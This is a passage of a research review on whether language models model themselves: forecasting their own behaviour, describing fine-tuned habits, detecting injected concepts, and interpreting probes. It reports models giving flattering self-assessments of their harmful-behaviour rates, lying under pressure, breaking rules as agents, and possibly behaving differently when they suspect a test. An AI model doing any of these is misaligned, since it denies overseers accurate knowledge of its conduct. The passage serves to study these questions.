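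Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts. They built the training questions from about 100 datasets by editing a model's prompts and recording how its answers changed. Training on a mixture of tasks improved the average skill of three models from different developers on four datasets excluded from training. Training on a single task often helped with others, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably. The models were also trained only on long simulated conversations, where they predicted how a judge would rate their later behaviour after an edit. Two then improved on the ordinary tasks, and the third got worse.

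These gains don't seem to depend much on a model's access to itself. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could, though in another pair, Qwen and GPT-OSS, the models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Much of what the models learned may therefore be how language models in general respond to prompts. The benchmark measures self-prediction in a broad sense, but it can't detect an influence model because it tests how inputs change a model's outputs, not how those outputs change what comes later.

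### Forecasting habits

A model can simulate a single answer more easily than its behaviour across hundreds of situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict how often they would behave in particular ways. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Eight others covered behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. Blandfort and Pawar ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

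The score for each set of forecasts was its correlation with the measured rates, so a forecaster scored well by predicting in which situations the behaviour is more common. The same questions were also asked about "capable AI agents in general".

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
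| The model on AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

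Giving a model more information made its answers about itself more accurate, but they still predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. When the model was given the exact questions, its answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The newest and largest models were not clearly different, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

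One possible reason is that there was little to know about any particular model. On factual questions, models mostly found the same subjects difficult, and only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But in the evaluations of agents' rule-following, about 97 per cent was. There, models' answers about themselves predicted their own behaviour better than their answers about AI in general, with correlations of 0.11 against −0.09 on one evaluation and 0.22 against 0.02 on the other. Yet other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. When models were given the exact questions, their forecasts of their own behaviour still had a correlation of 0.12 with that behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar removed what the average of other models predicted. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, but they caution that it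 could also come from reading the questions well.

Asking about "you" did clearly change the models' answers, mainly by making them more flattering. Working from a description, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. They also rated themselves more highly when a high score reflected well on them.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow forecasts, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before it. This is another kind of performative prediction. For example, a model might give in to objections 30 per cent of the time, but only 24 per cent after it learns to report the 30 per cent rate. As with the concert forecasts, repeated retraining could make the report match the behaviour.

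The size of this problem depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues updated the correct answers as their model changed, but the results did not differ significantly from those with answers recorded at the start. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a more basic reason that habits are hard to report. A network computes each answer in a single run, so fine-tuning can connect a report about that answer to the computation that produces it. A habit is a rate over hundreds of situations, which no single run contains, so the network can only memorise the rate as a fact.

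### Describing a habit that training has just added

Models can sometimes describe a strong habit they learned in fine-tuning, even if the training never mentions it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked how they approached such decisions. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which reviews their work, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Others trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

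Song and colleagues point out that, in pretraining text, people who post dangerous code may also describe it as dangerous. A model that learns to write code like theirs could therefore learn to describe it as they do. If so, its accurate description would come from imitating a familiar type of author, without using information about its own behaviour.

A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, no text on the web could have linked them to a type of person. But, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves instead of observing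 their decisions as they made them.

The change that gives a model both a habit and an accurate description of it can be very small. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced both with a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of adjustment to a weight matrix W. It adds the product of one column and one row, giving W + baᵀ. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. The representations for different tasks were independent of each other.

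This suggests that one internal direction may make a model both choose risky options and use words associated with risk. The behaviour and the description would then have a common cause, and neither would depend on the other. Similarly, a person who grows up in France may cook with butter and call their cooking French without inferring the label from their recipes. The experiments therefore show that a model can describe itself accurately even when no text supplied the description, but they do not test source tracking or an influence model.

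### Noticing an injected concept

Questions about behaviour can't show whether a model has access to its own internal activity. Jack Lindsey tested for such access directly by changing Claude models' internal activity and asking if they noticed. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

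Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, at the best layer and strength. Lindsey counted a trial only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own strange words. When nothing was injected, the ordinary Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied any injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

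An injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors led to reports of an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at greater strength. But when he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes 42 per cent of the time with an injection and 20 per cent without. Only two of 50 replies showed signs that the model had detected the concept.

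A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Psychologists combine them in a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion to standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that detects 20 per cent of injections with 1 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 1.5. One that detects 60 per cent with 30 per cent false alarms has a d′ of only 0.8. Training can raise sensitivity a great deal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) measured a d′ of 5.15 in a model that had trained to notice injections, using vectors that it had not trained on.

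Other models show the effect without such training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reported 53.9 per cent of injections at its best layer, and a Llama model with 405 billion reported 31.7 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama had 50. With so few trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

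In their controls, the models were just as likely at many layers to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At one layer where this didn't happen, an injected Qwen said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injection, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains part of it.

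The models were also much worse at naming the injected concept than at noticing the injection. Correct identifications peaked at about 14 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong identifications were "apple". In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's name into the conversation before the question. This improved Qwen's naming of the concept more than its detection of the injection. They conclude that models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess what it is.

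Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell that an anomaly is internal. They added trials in which they stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept but did not change its internal activity. The Llama and Qwen models that had detected injections often reported one in these trials too. When the researchers also offered "a manipulation of the text" as an answer, Llama chose among the three options at close to chance, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The models seem to have detected some kind of anomaly without identifying its source.

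*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly can be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. The disagreement is partly about words. A person who feels that something is wrong, but can't say whether they are tired or ill, still has some access to their own state. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model also represents its internal state *as* a state. A program that printed "my activity has changed" whenever a total exceeded some limit would detect injections reliably without representing its state that way. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an argument that noticing is the strongest part of the test, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

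None of this directly tests an ability in the opening section's table. The closest ability is source tracking, applied to internal states instead of tokens, and only the extra trials of Singh and colleagues required it. Models have done better on a simpler test of source tracking. Lindsey injected a word while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the word it was "thinking" about and also copy the sentence exactly, so it had not confused the injection with the text.

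Pretraining alone did not produce the effect in Lindsey's tests. Base models often reported injections when there were none, and no base model did better than chance overall. Models don't normally encounter injections during training, so any ability to notice them must be a by-product of something else, such as a general mechanism for detecting activity that doesn't fit the context. The effect is therefore evidence about what networks can represent, but it gives little reason to think that training to predict text favors a self-model.

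### Other explanations for success

A model can pass each of these tests in an easier way that doesn't require a self-model. The table lists the main alternatives, including those that apply to self-recognition.

| Alternative explanation | What it can imitate | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Text about AI in the corpus | Self-description and self-prediction | Ask the same question about AI in general, or train the model on a random fact |
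| Clues in the input | Introspection | Give the same input to a classifier that has no access to the model |
| Style | Self-recognition | Have another model imitate the style |
| Low surprise | Self-recognition | Include famous texts that the model has memorised |
| Similarity between models | Self-prediction and self-recognition | Compare the model with a near twin |
| Role markers | Source tracking | Put the same text in the user's turn and in the assistant's |
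| A bias towards yes | Introspection | Ask absurd questions during the injection |

Researchers can easily overlook clues in the input that reveal the answer. In one line of research, a model sees sentences with labels that researchers have computed from its internal activity, then has to label new sentences. The labels can be guessed from the sentences themselves, so success does not necessarily require access to that activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well as the models using only the network's initial representations of the words, before any of its layers had processed them. When they replaced the original labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

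Another problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this, so the very low misconduct rates they measured in some leading models might not reflect how those models behave elsewhere.

A test of self-recognition can't rule out every alternative explanation without also removing the ability it is meant to measure. In a new conversation, a model has no record of having written a text, so it can recognise the text only by features such as its style or how unsurprising it is. If researchers matched two texts on all these features, even an ideal recogniser would have to guess. People recognise their old diaries by the handwriting, and that still counts as recognition. Relying on style is a problem only if the test can't distinguish recognising one's own writing from recognising chatbot writing in general. Llama denied writing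 the texts it had written as a pirate, which suggests that its judgements were closer to the latter.

Role markers are legitimate evidence of who wrote a text, so a test of source tracking has to include cases where the marker names the wrong author, as when researchers insert text into a model's reply. The test also has to measure both whether the model notices where the text came from and whether that affects what it does with the text. For example, a model could correctly say that it had guessed the blood type "AB" and still recommend a transfusion based on that guess.

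### Whether a model uses what researchers can read

Researchers can also look for a self-model inside the network. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity and predicts some fact, such as whether the network wrote the text it is reading. If the probe is accurate, the activity contains information about that fact, but the network may not use it.

A tiny network shows why. Suppose its activity consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output depends only on h₁. If h₂ is 1 for the network's own text and −1 for everyone else's, a probe can identify the author perfectly from h₂. But changing h₂ has no effect on what the network does. In a real network, pushing the activity a short distance α in direction v changes an output score by about

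α (g · v),

where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activity. If v is at right angles to g, the push has almost no effect, however accurately a probe can read the author's identity along v.

Ackerman and Panickssery could read an authorship direction in Llama's base version, but the direction had no effect on the model's answers. Such information can be present because it helps with something else. For example, representing whether a text is cheerful helps a network predict the next word. If chatbots write more cheerfully than people, a probe for "text by a chatbot" may just be measuring cheerfulness.

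In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect ten concepts they associate with self-consciousness, including intention, planning and knowing what one doesn't know. Most of the concepts were easiest to detect in the middle layers. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity in the directions the probes had found. This did not make most models better at the corresponding tasks, and strong pushes made performance much worse, in some cases reducing accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning did improve one Llama model on the two concepts they tried.

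It's doubtful that these probes detected a self-model. Each one learned to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to a set of questions, and the questions about intention came from a dataset on what online shoppers want to buy. A network could represent these answers without representing any intention of its own.

If a push has no effect, the network may still use the information. It may store the information in several places, so that changing one leaves the others intact, or read it along a slightly different direction from the probe. Information can also affect the network's processing without reaching its answer, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this shift.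 *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar hidden signal in a smaller Qwen model. It also describes an experiment in which removing internal directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Changing a representation may change a model's statements about itself even if the representation isn't about the model. Alcohol changes what people say about themselves, but it doesn't represent them. To show that the representation is about the model, the change must also have the effects expected of such a representation and leave unrelated abilities alone. For source tracking, researchers could alter only the network's record of who entered "blood type AB", without changing the text or its role markers. If the network uses that record, it should rely on the entry less when the record marks it as the network's own guess, and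 more when the record marks it as typed by a nurse. Its ability to read the form should stay the same. When G. and Lindsey replaced what a model had stored about the user's question, the model changed its answer about who had written the start of its reply. They did not test whether the replacement also changed how much the model relied on the content of that reply.
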